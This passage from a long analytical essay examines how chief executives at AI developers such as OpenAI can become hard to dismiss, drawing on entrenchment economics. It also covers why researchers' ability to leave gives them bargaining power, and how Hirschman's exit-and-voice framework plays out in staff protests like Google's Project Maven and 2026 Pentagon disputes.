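OpenAI's recent history partly fits this pattern. To return in November 2023, Sam Altman gave up his board seat and accepted an investigation into his conduct. He regained the seat in March 2024, after the investigation ended, and the board announced three other new directors the same day. One of them, Fidji Simo, later became a senior executive under him. How much say Altman had in choosing them is not public. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 amid a run of safety incidents, when, under the model,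 a chief executive should have less influence. Pressure from regulators or the directors' own worries could explain his appointment equally well.

### Legal defenses

Shleifer and Vishny deliberately left out the best-known ways of protecting management, such as staggered boards and poison pills. With a staggered board, only some directors face election each year, so an outsider usually needs two elections to win a majority. A poison pill lets other shareholders buy stock at a discount if a hostile bidder acquires too much, which dilutes the bidder's stake. Neither defense makes a particular manager more valuable, and directors adopt them knowing their effects.

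*What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell, 2009) measures entrenchment with an index that gives a company one point for each of six provisions. Four limit shareholders' voting power: staggered boards, limits on amending the bylaws, and supermajority requirements for mergers and for charter changes. The other two are poison pills and golden parachutes (payments to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover). Companies with higher scores had lower market values relative to their assets. From 1990 to 2003, an investor who bought companies that scored zero and bet against those that scored five or six would have earned an abnormal return of about 7 percent a year.

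Bebchuk and his colleagues acknowledged that managers of poorly valued companies may simply be keener to protect themselves. They found that high scores on their index in 1990 went with low valuations years later, even after controlling for valuations in 1990, but this doesn't settle which causes which. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Matters in Governance?* (2017) challenges studies that rely on such indices. In *Which antitakeover provisions deter takeovers?*, Karpoff, Schonlau and Wehrly found that only four of 24 provisions consistently made takeovers less likely between 1995 and 2020. Companies with golden parachutes were more likely to be takeover targets.

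These defenses protect managers from shareholders and bidders, but do not stop a board from dismissing its chief executive. They also matter little at OpenAI, where the Foundation appoints the directors, or at Meta and SpaceX, where founders control the votes. If Altman is hard to remove, it must be for some other reason.

### Why boards rarely dismiss chief executives

Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, tried to measure how reluctant boards are to fire chief executives. He gathered data on chief executives who left large American companies between 1970 and 2006 and used news reports to decide which departures were involuntary. Boards fired about 2 percent of chief executives a year. In Taylor's model, a board gradually learns its chief executive's ability from profits and other signals, such as market share, and fires her when its estimate falls low enough. He then calculated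 how costly a dismissal would have to seem to boards for them to fire so few.

The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011), which draws on an interview with Taylor, reports that boards acted as if dismissing a chief executive cost $1.3 billion. Of this, $300 million was a real cost to the company, such as severance pay and disruption. Taylor attributed the other $1 billion to entrenchment, meaning costs that fall on directors rather than shareholders, such as losing a business ally. Without entrenchment, boards in his model would fire 13 percent of chief executives a year, and shareholder value would rise by 3 percent. The dollar amounts are rough. In his own summary of the research, Taylor says only that boards act as if the total were at least $200 million.

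The $1 billion is also a residual, so it could include real costs that Taylor's model missed. He found almost no entrenchment cost in the larger half of S&P 500 companies, perhaps because their directors care more about their public reputations. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble those companies more than they resemble the average one, so their directors' personal comfort may matter less than the actual damage a dismissal would do, including any damage the executive has made more likely.

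Lyman (2025), in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, extended Taylor's approach to cover pay, using data on North American listed companies up to 2019. Boards in this sample fired about 3 percent of chief executives a year. A board that is reluctant to fire its chief executive must use pay as motivation instead, and Lyman estimates that eliminating entrenchment would reduce average pay by 9.1 percent. The most able fifth of chief executives gain by far the most from entrenchment, about $907,000 a year each, compared with $45,000 for the least able fifth. More independent boards are only slightly better at firing chief executives.

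Lyman also finds that boards learn slowly. After 15 years, about 40 percent of their initial uncertainty about a chief executive's ability remains. Among executives better paid than 90 percent of their peers, roughly one in four is worse than the average replacement and has been lucky, so directors who believe their chief executive is irreplaceable could easily be wrong.

Peters and Wagner found that chief executives of the largest American companies earn $40,000 to $90,000 more for each extra percentage point of dismissal risk. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that powerful executives arrange their own terms, because if entrenched executives could set both their pay and their job security, the best-paid ones should be among the safest.

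### What protected managers do

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, studied what managers do when they are better protected from hostile takeovers. From 1985 to 1991, 30 American states passed business combination laws, which stopped a hostile buyer from merging with its target or selling the target's assets for three to five years unless the target's board had agreed beforehand. Each law applied to companies incorporated in that state, wherever their factories were. They could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware, which passed its law in 1988, and the other by a company incorporated in California, which had no such law. Because both factories were exposed to New York's economy, the comparison would help separate the effect of Delaware's law from the effect of local economic conditions.

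Bertrand and Mullainathan used 224,188 annual observations of factories from 1976 to 1995 to study state antitakeover laws. After a law passed, production workers' wages rose by about 1 percent and white-collar wages by about 4 percent. Companies closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, so their overall size did not change. Productivity declined, and return on capital fell by nearly 1 percent. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that protected managers tend to prefer a quiet life to building an empire. Few people would describe the leaders of AI companies as preferring a quiet life.

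Later research casts doubt on the study's premise that these laws made managers safer. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, showed that the size and direction of such a law's effect depend on other laws, court decisions and a company's existing defenses, although they still found some effects after allowing for these. Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, is more skeptical. Most companies could already block a hostile bid, because Delaware's highest court approved the poison pill in 1985 and a board can adopt one in a day. The usual statistical method can also mislead if effects build up over time, because its comparison group can include companies that an earlier law already covers. Using methods designed to avoid this problem, Baker found little evidence of consistent effects, and Baker (2025), in *The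 Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, reaches the same conclusion. If the laws did not make managers safer, Bertrand and Mullainathan's results are not evidence of how safe managers behave.

### OpenAI's computing deals

OpenAI's agreements for computing power are a good place to look for manager-specific investment because they are large and Altman has been closely involved in them. In November 2025, he put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

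OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and the chip designer AMD would bind it under any chief executive, and the companies announced no condition that Sam Altman stay. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and in November it agreed to buy $38 billion from Amazon over seven years. Its agreement with AMD covers six gigawatts of processors and lets OpenAI acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing if it deploys the chips on schedule and AMD's share price rises far enough.

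The agreement with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was looser. In September 2025, the two companies announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI deployed ten gigawatts of its systems. Two months later, Nvidia warned shareholders that the companies might never reach a final agreement, and in February 2026 it put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round instead. Until then, the plan depended on goodwill, including between Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A successor might have found it harder to preserve the plan, but even Altman did not get the full $100 billion.

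OpenAI's 2025 purchase of io, a hardware company co-founded by the designer Jony Ive, combines both kinds of agreement. OpenAI owns io, but Ive's design firm, LoveFrom, remained independent while taking on design work for OpenAI. In a joint letter announcing the deal, Altman and Ive described their collaboration as built on friendship. Before dismissing Altman, a board would have to consider whether Ive would work as willingly for someone else.

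A company's relationships with governments may also depend on one executive. In January 2025, Altman joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan with the investor SoftBank and other partners to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. A chief executive whom officials know and like may get permits and export licenses more easily. But these relationships can become a liability. In June 2025, after falling out with Elon Musk, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies.

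Even contracts that bind the company can make its leader harder to replace. OpenAI has to keep raising money to pay for the capacity it has ordered, and Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator before OpenAI, is an exceptional fundraiser. If he can raise money on slightly better terms than a successor could, that advantage is worth far more when the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars than when it needs a few billion. The railroad executive benefits from the upgrade for the same reason. How much this protects Altman depends on whether OpenAI can back out of its plans. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. That figure covers a shorter period than the $1.4 trillion, but it suggests that some of the larger sum was flexible.

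### Entrenchment or real value

No public evidence shows that Altman chose these deals to protect his position. A simpler explanation is that frontier models need huge amounts of computing power whoever runs the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a former researcher, not an investor, yet Anthropic agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft. If companies with very different leaders make similar investments, the investments are probably not specific to one manager.

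Some executives are also expensive to lose because they are good at the job, even if they have never tried to make themselves indispensable. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tracked top managers as they moved between companies and found that individual managers affected a wide range of investment, financial and organizational decisions. Lyman estimates that at a median-sized company, a chief executive at the 95th percentile of ability brings in $155 million more a year than one at the 5th.

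A chief executive's departure can make a company lose value, or lead its partners and staff to threaten to leave, whether he was skilled or entrenched. These reactions therefore do little to show which he was. His earlier choices would be better evidence. Rejecting an equally good deal that depended less on him, or leaving a promise unwritten when the other side was willing to sign, would be strong evidence of entrenchment. Keeping deputies away from important partners would also suggest it. An executive who wrote agreements down, introduced partners to his colleagues and welcomed scrutiny of large commitments would be more likely to owe his position to skill. Most of this evidence is in board minutes and private correspondence, which outsiders rarely see.

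According to stewardship theory, managers are not necessarily self-serving. In "Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management" (1997), James Davis, David Schoorman and Lex Donaldson argued that some managers identify with their organization so closely that they get more satisfaction from serving it than from serving themselves. They thought companies do best when owners trust such a manager, or steward, and give her discretion. Tight controls frustrate a steward and may push her toward the selfish behavior the owners feared, but a selfish manager will exploit owners who trust her.

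Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. A stewardship theorist could infer that he was not working for the money. Under Shleifer and Vishny's model, the same fact is a reason to worry, because a manager's own shares are what restrain her from overinvesting. A manager who owns no shares, and who values freedom of action more than money, loses nothing financially when a wasteful project makes her harder to remove.

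A manager's motives matter less to the board's position than this disagreement might suggest. A devoted executive may make personal promises because they are the quickest way to get things done, and become as hard to remove as a selfish one. Stewardship theory is more persuasive as a warning about remedies, since heavy-handed controls could drive away a trustworthy executive.

Owners may benefit from some entrenchment. *Executive Compensation and the Optimality of Managerial Entrenchment*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, argues that entrenchment makes promises of deferred pay credible, because a manager with a secure job can expect to stay long enough to collect it. Shleifer and Vishny add that job security or generous severance could make a manager less inclined to make entrenching investments. By that logic, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose voting power already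 protects them, have less reason than Altman to seek protection through deals.

### Preparing a successor

A board can reduce an executive's bargaining power by preparing someone else to do his job, without judging his motives. Suppose a deputy learns enough about project B to make it worth 90 under her instead of 80. The gap between its value under the incumbent and under her shrinks to 5, so he wins 2.5 and the owners keep 92.5 instead of 87.5. He also has less reason to choose B. He now prefers it only if he owns less than a third of the company, when previously any stake below 60 percent was enough. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a stronger successor would also weaken the incumbent's influence over board appointments.

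At an AI developer, a credible successor would need to know the main investors, suppliers and officials personally, and what the company had promised them. The board could require a second executive to attend major negotiations, and could refuse contracts that depend on the chief executive staying. OpenAI's board had no settled successor in November 2023, when it named two interim chief executives within three days.

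Preparing a successor is difficult because the incumbent usually decides what deputies learn and whom they meet, and may see a strong one as a threat. Tesla addressed this in the stock award that its shareholders approved for Elon Musk in November 2025. Musk can earn the last two of its 12 parts only if he has helped to develop a framework for choosing his successor. He has little reason to hurry, since he can earn the other ten without doing so. A deputy whom the incumbent chose may also refuse to take over after a dismissal, so a plan that would work if the incumbent fell ill could fail in a dispute. Directors would need to ask candidates privately and in advance whether they would take over in that case.

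A successor also can't undo commitments the company has already made. To limit such commitments, Shleifer and Vishny suggest rationing capital, so that a manager has to show results before getting more to invest. A board could do this by approving computing contracts in stages, though it might lose capacity to competitors. These measures would not help much if the company's best researchers left with the old chief executive.

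## Why researchers who can leave have bargaining power

When a board dismisses a chief executive, the company keeps its computers and models, but these may be worth much less if the researchers leave too. Researchers can also use the possibility of leaving to get higher pay or more say in what the company builds, even when there is no dispute over who runs it.

### Skills that a company can't own

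In *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, Hart and Moore (1994) studied an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money but can't make a binding promise to keep working. Human capital is inalienable because nobody can separate a person's skills from the person. If the entrepreneur walks out, the investor can take at most the project's physical assets.

Hart and Moore's 1991 draft gives the example of a project that returns 10 in each period if the entrepreneur works on it, and whose assets are worthless if he doesn't. The entrepreneur can credibly agree to work for 2 in the current period and pay the investor 8, because an investor who isn't paid can seize the whole 10. But he can't credibly agree to the same terms for the next period, because when it begins he can threaten to quit before there is any money to seize, and bargain his pay up to 5. Investors who foresee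 this will lend less, so some profitable projects never get funded.

The investor's position improves if someone else can run the project, because the assets are then worth something without the entrepreneur. Preparing a successor helps a board for the same reason. A long employment contract helps much less, since American and British courts will not order an employee to keep working.

### Power without ownership

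People can also gain power from a company's resources without owning them. Rajan and Zingales (1998), in *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, argued that companies give employees power by controlling who has access to critical resources, such as a machine, an idea or a talented person. An employee with access can specialize in using the resource and so become hard to replace. Access can give better incentives than ownership because it brings power only to people who make the right investment. A researcher who never learns to use a computing cluster well gains little from access to it, but its owner could rent it out.

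*The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (Rajan and Zingales, 2001) illustrates the danger for owners with the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Institutional investors worried about the agency's direction tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. The executives had grown used to working with him and would have been less productive without him, so his talent gave him control over theirs.

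Rajan and Zingales concluded that the directors should have acted much earlier by deciding who reported to whom and who saw which clients. Most boards leave such matters to management. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be making sure several people understand each important training run and that research groups don't depend on a single leader.

They also argued that easier access to finance had weakened owners, because a group of employees who could raise money could leave and buy the same equipment. At the frontier of AI, equipment is again a serious obstacle, though some founders can raise very large sums. Thinking Machines, a startup led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in its first large round in July 2025, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，北大校友翁荔官宣离职，AI 时代最好的对齐是照顾好自己* (2026). In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* relayed a Financial Times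 report that Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, had raised $1.2 billion for a company he founded with other senior people from Google. But OpenAI expects to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing by 2030, so most researchers who want to keep training the largest models have to join an established rival.

### A bargaining example

Suppose a company earns 100 with its research team and 40 without it, and the team could earn 30 elsewhere. The two sides would earn 70 in total if they separated, so staying together creates a surplus of 30. If they split the surplus equally, the team gets 30 + 15 = 45 and the company keeps 40 + 15 = 55.

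If a rival raises its offer to 50, the surplus shrinks to 10. The team then gets 55 and the company 45, although nobody has moved and the team is no more productive. Each further 1 the rival offers raises the team's pay by 0.5, until the offer reaches 60. Above that, the team leaves, because matching the offer would leave the company with less than the 40 it can get without the team.

The company can strengthen its own bargaining position by becoming less dependent on the team. If it trained enough other people that it could earn 60 without the team, and the team's outside offer was still 30, the team would get 35 and the company 65.

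Equal splitting assumes that talks might break down for good whenever one side refuses an offer. In some other bargaining models, people leave only if they choose to, and a rival's offer matters only if it is better than what the team would get anyway. An offer of 30 would not raise the pay of a team already getting 45, and the company would match an offer of 50 rather than pay 55. Outside offers still set a minimum for the team's pay, but the team gains less from offers it doesn't intend to accept.

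### Leaving together or separately

A joint threat to leave is stronger than separate threats if the researchers can cover for one another. Suppose the team has a data group and a training group. Each could earn 15 elsewhere, and the company would still earn 85 if it lost one of them. *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1993) models a company whose employees can reopen pay talks at any time before production. If one employee leaves, the company has to bargain again with the rest.

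If the data group left, the company would earn 85 with the training group and 40 without it. The training group could then bargain its pay up to 30, leaving the company with 55. If both groups stay and get *w* each, the company keeps 100 − 2*w*. Keeping the data group is therefore worth 45 − 2*w* to the company, and staying is worth *w* − 15 to the data group. These two amounts are equal when *w* is 20. The groups get 40 in total by bargaining separately, compared with 45 if they threaten to leave together.

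The result reverses if the groups need each other. Suppose the company would earn only 55 after losing one group. By the same reasoning, each group can get 25 by bargaining separately, because its departure would destroy most of the team's value. Together they get 50, which is 5 more than they would get by bargaining jointly. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, found the same pattern in a model of unions, where workers who can replace each other organize jointly and those who complement each other organize separately.

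Companies can respond by hiring more people than they would otherwise need. Stole and Zwiebel show that this reduces what each employee can demand, because losing any one of them matters less. A company can also try to divide the team. In the case where the groups can cover for each other, it could pay the data group 25 to commit to staying. The training group would then add only 15 to earnings, which is what it could get elsewhere, so the company could keep it for 15 and have 60 left. However, nobody can make a fully binding commitment to stay, though shares that an employee loses by leaving come close.

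### How nonprofits come to serve their staff

In an ordinary company, shareholders can counter pressure from staff by tying executives' pay to profits. Nonprofits have no shareholders to do this. Glaeser (2002) argued in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* that nonprofits therefore tend to become something like workers' cooperatives, run to suit their elite employees.

In Glaeser's model, a manager, who stands for both the chief executive and the board, chooses the amount of output, N, and its character, X. Elite workers such as professors or doctors want a high X, but donors want X to be zero. The manager's ideal lies in between, and *g* measures how strongly she cares about it. Workers can obstruct her or criticize her in the press, which lowers her payoff by C for each unit by which X falls short of what they want.

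Raising X by one unit loses *d* in donations but saves σB in wages, because people will accept somewhat lower pay for work they like. Each unit of output costs K to produce and sells for a lower price, P, so donations and the endowment have to cover the difference. If the price doesn't depend on X, and X is still below the manager's ideal, she stops raising it where

f′(N)(*d* − σB)/(K − P) = C + *g*

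The left side is the value she puts on the output lost by raising X slightly. The right side is her gain from having happier workers and a product closer to her own taste. A larger endowment pays for more output, and the value she puts on an extra unit, f′(N), falls as output rises, so she gives up some output to please the workers. Donors therefore tend to control a nonprofit when it is young and poor, and elite workers gain control as it grows rich. Because boards can easily check salaries, workers mostly gain control over their work rather than higher pay.

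Glaeser supports this with the history of universities, hospitals, art museums and the Catholic Church. Stanford University dismissed the economist Edward Ross around 1900 because his left-wing views annoyed Jane Stanford, its only trustee. By 1970, after decades in which colleges grew richer and professors campaigned, nearly all four-year colleges had tenure. Massachusetts General Hospital's trustees put a retired sea captain in charge in 1825, but doctors later took over admissions, appointments and teaching at most hospitals. Museum curators gained less independence because museums still rely on donors for new art. As the medieval Church became richer, popes gradually took the power to appoint bishops away from kings and nobles.

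Hospitals provide the best evidence that money matters, because government programs and new kinds of insurers paid them less after about 1980, and doctors lost some of their control. In the other cases, wealth and staff power mostly grew together over long periods while much else changed. Medicine also became too specialized for someone without medical training, such as a sea captain, to manage, which would have helped doctors even in a poor hospital. Glaeser considers whether universities turned to research because students wanted it, but argues that teaching colleges such as Amherst still compete well for students.

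He doesn't think staff control has done great harm. Nonprofits still have to compete for customers and donors, and their staff often believe in the mission. At an AI developer, staff might push for more caution than the directors want, as the resignations over safety at OpenAI suggest.

OpenAI seems to fit Glaeser's model in some ways, because it began as a nonprofit with self-selecting directors and a small group of elite researchers. But it never had an endowment large enough to let it ignore outsiders, and the model implies that an organization short of money will pay more attention to those who supply it. OpenAI's for-profit business can also give researchers shares, so they can use their bargaining power to get money as well as control.

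### Hiring a team without buying the company

Since 2024, large technology companies have repeatedly hired a startup's leaders and licensed its technology, or bought a minority stake, while leaving the company formally independent. This is usually faster than an acquisition and can avoid a long merger review. Regulators sometimes treat these deals as mergers anyway. In September 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of staff from Inflection, a chatbot developer, counted as a merger, but allowed the deal.

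The figures below come from the companies and from press reports at the time.

| Deal | Payment | Original investors | Remaining company and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Got back about 1.1 to 1.5 times their investment | Most of the 70 or so employees left; a new chief executive turned to selling AI to businesses |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Sold their shares at about 2.5 times the previous valuation | Both founders and about 30 of 130 employees left; the rest kept running the chatbot service |
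| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% of the company | Received cash and kept their shares | Employees with vested shares received cash too; Scale laid off 14% of its staff a month later |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Received about half of the payment | About 40 people left; a rival, Cognition, bought the company within days and gave all remaining employees a share of the proceeds |

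Microsoft and Google had reasons to pay investors even though the staff were free to leave. They wanted to use the startups' technology and avoid lawsuits. About $30 million of Microsoft's payment was reportedly for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring. Founders who may want to raise money again also have a reason to look after their investors.

The remaining employees had less protection. Many at Windsurf stood to get little or nothing until Cognition stepped in, and three weeks later Cognition laid off 30 of them and offered the rest buyouts. Character.AI later went bankrupt, and Dent (2026) reports in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* that it has sold itself to a little-known buyer. Losing its founders may have contributed, but the company had also faced lawsuits over harm to teenagers, so the bankruptcy is not clear evidence of the founders' value.

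Similar deals have continued at higher prices. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from the chip designer Groq and hired its founder. CNBC valued the deal at $20 billion. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to license the AI startup Poolside's model-building software and hire 109 of its staff, and that a letter about the deal stated it was not an acquisition.

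Meta also recruited individuals in 2025. Altman said in June that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta's technology chief told staff that only a few senior people could get such sums. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer of about $125 million over four years, then accepted after Meta doubled it.

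A company that hires researchers one at a time need not pay their old company's investors anything. Thinking Machines lost one co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, to Meta in October 2025 and two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, to OpenAI in January 2026. Another co-founder, Lilian Weng, resigned in July, days after the company released its first model. Her farewell letter gave poor health as the reason, according to 爱范儿. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that her new work at OpenAI concerns recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.

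OpenAI did not keep all of them either. In August 2026, Metz moved to Meta (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*) and Zoph announced a move to Google DeepMind (机器之心, 2026, *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了*). A company that attracts researchers with a better offer can lose them to another better offer within months.

### What holds researchers in place

Departing researchers can't take the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the company's data or its computing clusters. They know which methods worked and which failed, and that knowledge can save a rival months of experiments, but it goes out of date quickly. Rajan and Zingales point out that if a company innovates fast enough, its technology may be obsolete by the time former employees have built an organization to use it. Fast innovation protects a company better against a new startup than against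 a rival that already has thousands of engineers.

Shares usually vest over time, typically four years, and an employee who leaves early loses those that have not vested. Rajan and Zingales call delayed vesting additional glue. Delayed vesting retains employees best when the share price has risen since the grant, because staying is then worth far more than an ordinary salary. But a rich rival can offer to replace what the employee gives up. Competition has also led employers to loosen vesting terms. New employees at technology companies have often had to stay a year before any shares vested, but OpenAI cut this period to six months in 2025 and then abolished it, the Wall Street Journal reported.

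Trade-secret law forbids people from taking confidential files or using specific secrets in a new job, but not from using their general skills. The line can be hard to draw for a researcher who remembers how a training run was set up. Copying files is much riskier than relying on memory. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google's self-driving car project for a startup that Uber bought, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret. Uber had settled a related lawsuit by giving Waymo, Google's sister company, shares worth about $245 million.

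Non-compete agreements, which bar people from working for a rival for some time after they leave, limit mobility more directly. California, where most leading American AI developers are based, makes them void for ordinary employees, with an exception for people who sell a business. British courts enforce them if they are no wider than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year for some British staff and paying those staff during that time.

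In the bargaining example, suppose a year's delay reduces the value of the team's outside option from 30 to 10. The team's pay falls from 45 to 35, even if nobody tries to leave. Michigan accidentally legalized non-competes in 1985 when it repealed an older law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) found that inventors there then changed employers about 8 percent less often, relative to inventors in other states that did not enforce them. The effect was larger for inventors with narrow specialties, which many AI researchers probably have.

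Employers have sometimes limited mobility by agreeing not to recruit from each other. In 2010, the US Justice Department made Google, Apple and several other companies end such agreements, and four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by employees. Executives evidently thought outside offers would raise their employees' pay.

### Stars and everyone else

A few people have most of the individual bargaining power. Google wanted about 40 of Windsurf's employees and left more than 200 behind, and Meta's largest offers went to a very small number of researchers. Others may be just as skilled, but their skill does little to improve their outside options if rivals can't recognize it.

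Even star researchers have less power at a large developer than at a startup. Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and several other senior people left OpenAI in 2024. Investors valued the company at $157 billion that October and $500 billion a year later. OpenAI might have done even better had they stayed, but it clearly could function without them. At a startup such as Inflection, a few founders and their closest colleagues could take most of the company's value with them if they left.

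The researchers at a large developer are therefore probably more like the groups in the example that can cover for each other. The company can absorb a few departures but not the loss of most of its staff, so researchers have the most power when they act together. This is hard to do because they have different offers and different amounts of unvested stock, and the company can give the most important ones a reason to stay. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in November 2023, but Microsoft had already offered to hire them all, which spared each of them the risk of leaving alone.

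A leader whom colleagues would follow out of the company can also turn their separate threats to leave into a joint one, as Maurice Saatchi did. Such a leader may be an outstanding researcher, or a chief executive who recruited the researchers and negotiated their pay. Directors considering dismissing that person have to estimate how many others would leave too, and they may not find out until after the dismissal. AI systems that take over research work could make such a walkout less damaging, if the company can keep running them without the people who left.

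## Exit, voice and loyalty among AI company staff

Researchers may also threaten to leave because they object to what their company is doing. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He asked how organizations recover when they start to perform badly. Customers can stop buying and members can quit, which he called exit. They can also complain, petition or vote for new leaders, which he called voice.

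### Hirschman's argument

Hirschman began by asking why competition from trucks had not forced Nigeria's railways to improve, though they were losing freight even on long routes where trains should have been cheaper. The shippers who would have complained loudest had switched to trucks, and the managers did not worry much about the lost revenue because the state covered the railways' losses.

When quality falls, the first customers to leave may be those who care most about it, provided they have somewhere better to go, whereas a price rise first drives away those who care least about the product. In Hirschman's example of a declining public school, the parents most concerned about education move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people most likely to have fought for improvement.

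Yet how well voice works also depends on whether people can leave. Managers can ignore a complaint from an employee who will stay regardless, but they have to take it more seriously when it comes from someone who might leave and whom they would miss. Hirschman concluded that being able to leave makes people less willing to use voice but more effective when they do.

A loyal member, meaning one who is attached to the organization, stays longer than she otherwise would and has a reason to push for change in the meantime. Hirschman compared this to a tariff that gives a struggling industry time to recover. But too much loyalty makes her threat to leave hard to believe. He described officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's administration, telling themselves that things would be worse without them. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters and discounted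 their objections because they were predictable.

Leaving doesn't always let a person escape the problem. Parents who choose a private school still live among people the public school educated. A researcher who resigns over a dangerous model would still be exposed to the danger if the company released it, so she has a reason to keep speaking out after she leaves.

### Losing a vote by leaving

Suppose 100 researchers work at a company that tests each model for ten weeks before release. Fifty-five want at least that much testing, and 45 would accept less. Of the 55, 15 will resign if management cuts testing below eight weeks, another 20 if it falls below five, and the remaining 20 will stay regardless. Management cuts testing to seven weeks and later to four. Each time, the unhappiest researchers leave before the staff vote on whether to return to ten weeks.

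| Weeks of testing | Votes for ten weeks | Votes against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| 7 | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| 4 | 20 | 45 | 31% |

After 15 people left, the majority for more testing became a minority, even though nobody had changed their mind. If those 15 had stayed until the first vote, their side would have won.

The 15 researchers might also have won without a vote. Suppose the company gains 10 by cutting testing to seven weeks and loses 1 for each researcher who resigns. A single resignation would not change management's decision, but a joint threat to resign would, because the company would lose 15 to gain 10. The threat has to come before the decision, because once the researchers have gone, restoring the testing won't bring them back unless they have promised to return. If replacements are easy to find and the company loses only 0.5 per departure, even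 the joint threat fails, because the total loss would be 7.5.

AI companies rarely let staff vote on decisions such as whether to launch a product. When managers do ask employees for their views before a launch, they hear only from those who haven't already left.

### Google and the Pentagon, 2018 and 2026

In 2018, Google employees learned that the company was supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that analyzed drone footage. About 4,000 signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to the text in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). They also warned that the contract would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent", an implicit threat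 of exit in which potential recruits would choose other employers.

About a dozen Google employees then resigned. Gizmodo (2018) reported that some had lost patience with how managers were handling objections, and one said, "The strongest possible statement I could take against this was to leave." Within weeks, Google told staff it would not renew the Maven contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) noted that the company kept working on Maven until the contract expired and said it would still work with militaries in other ways. The staff got much of what they asked for, though not an immediate cancellation or a complete ban on military work.

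Losing a dozen employees could hardly have hurt a company of Google's size, so the resignations probably mattered because they kept the story in the news and suggested that some of the other signers might also leave. More than 1,000 academics had also signed a petition, and many of Google's future researchers were studying under people like them.

In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that close to 600 employees had signed a letter opposing the deal when news of it leaked, and that the total later reached about 1,000. Alphabet's workforce had more than doubled since 2018, to roughly 190,000, and the share who signed fell from almost 5 percent that year to about half of 1 percent in 2026. Google told staff it was proud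 to work with the military.

Some of the difference comes from weaker voice. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal. Layoffs had also made people more nervous about their jobs. Google had already removed its weapons pledge from its website in February 2025, so employees could no longer accuse it of breaking a current rule.

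Exit had also become a weaker threat, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. A researcher who left Google for one of them would have gained nothing on this issue. Hirschman described the same problem among competing manufacturers whose products have similar defects, who can exchange their unhappy customers. Of the companies Nolan discusses, only Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon responded by labeling it a supply chain risk and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Google's managers could therefore argue that refusing was dangerous for the business.

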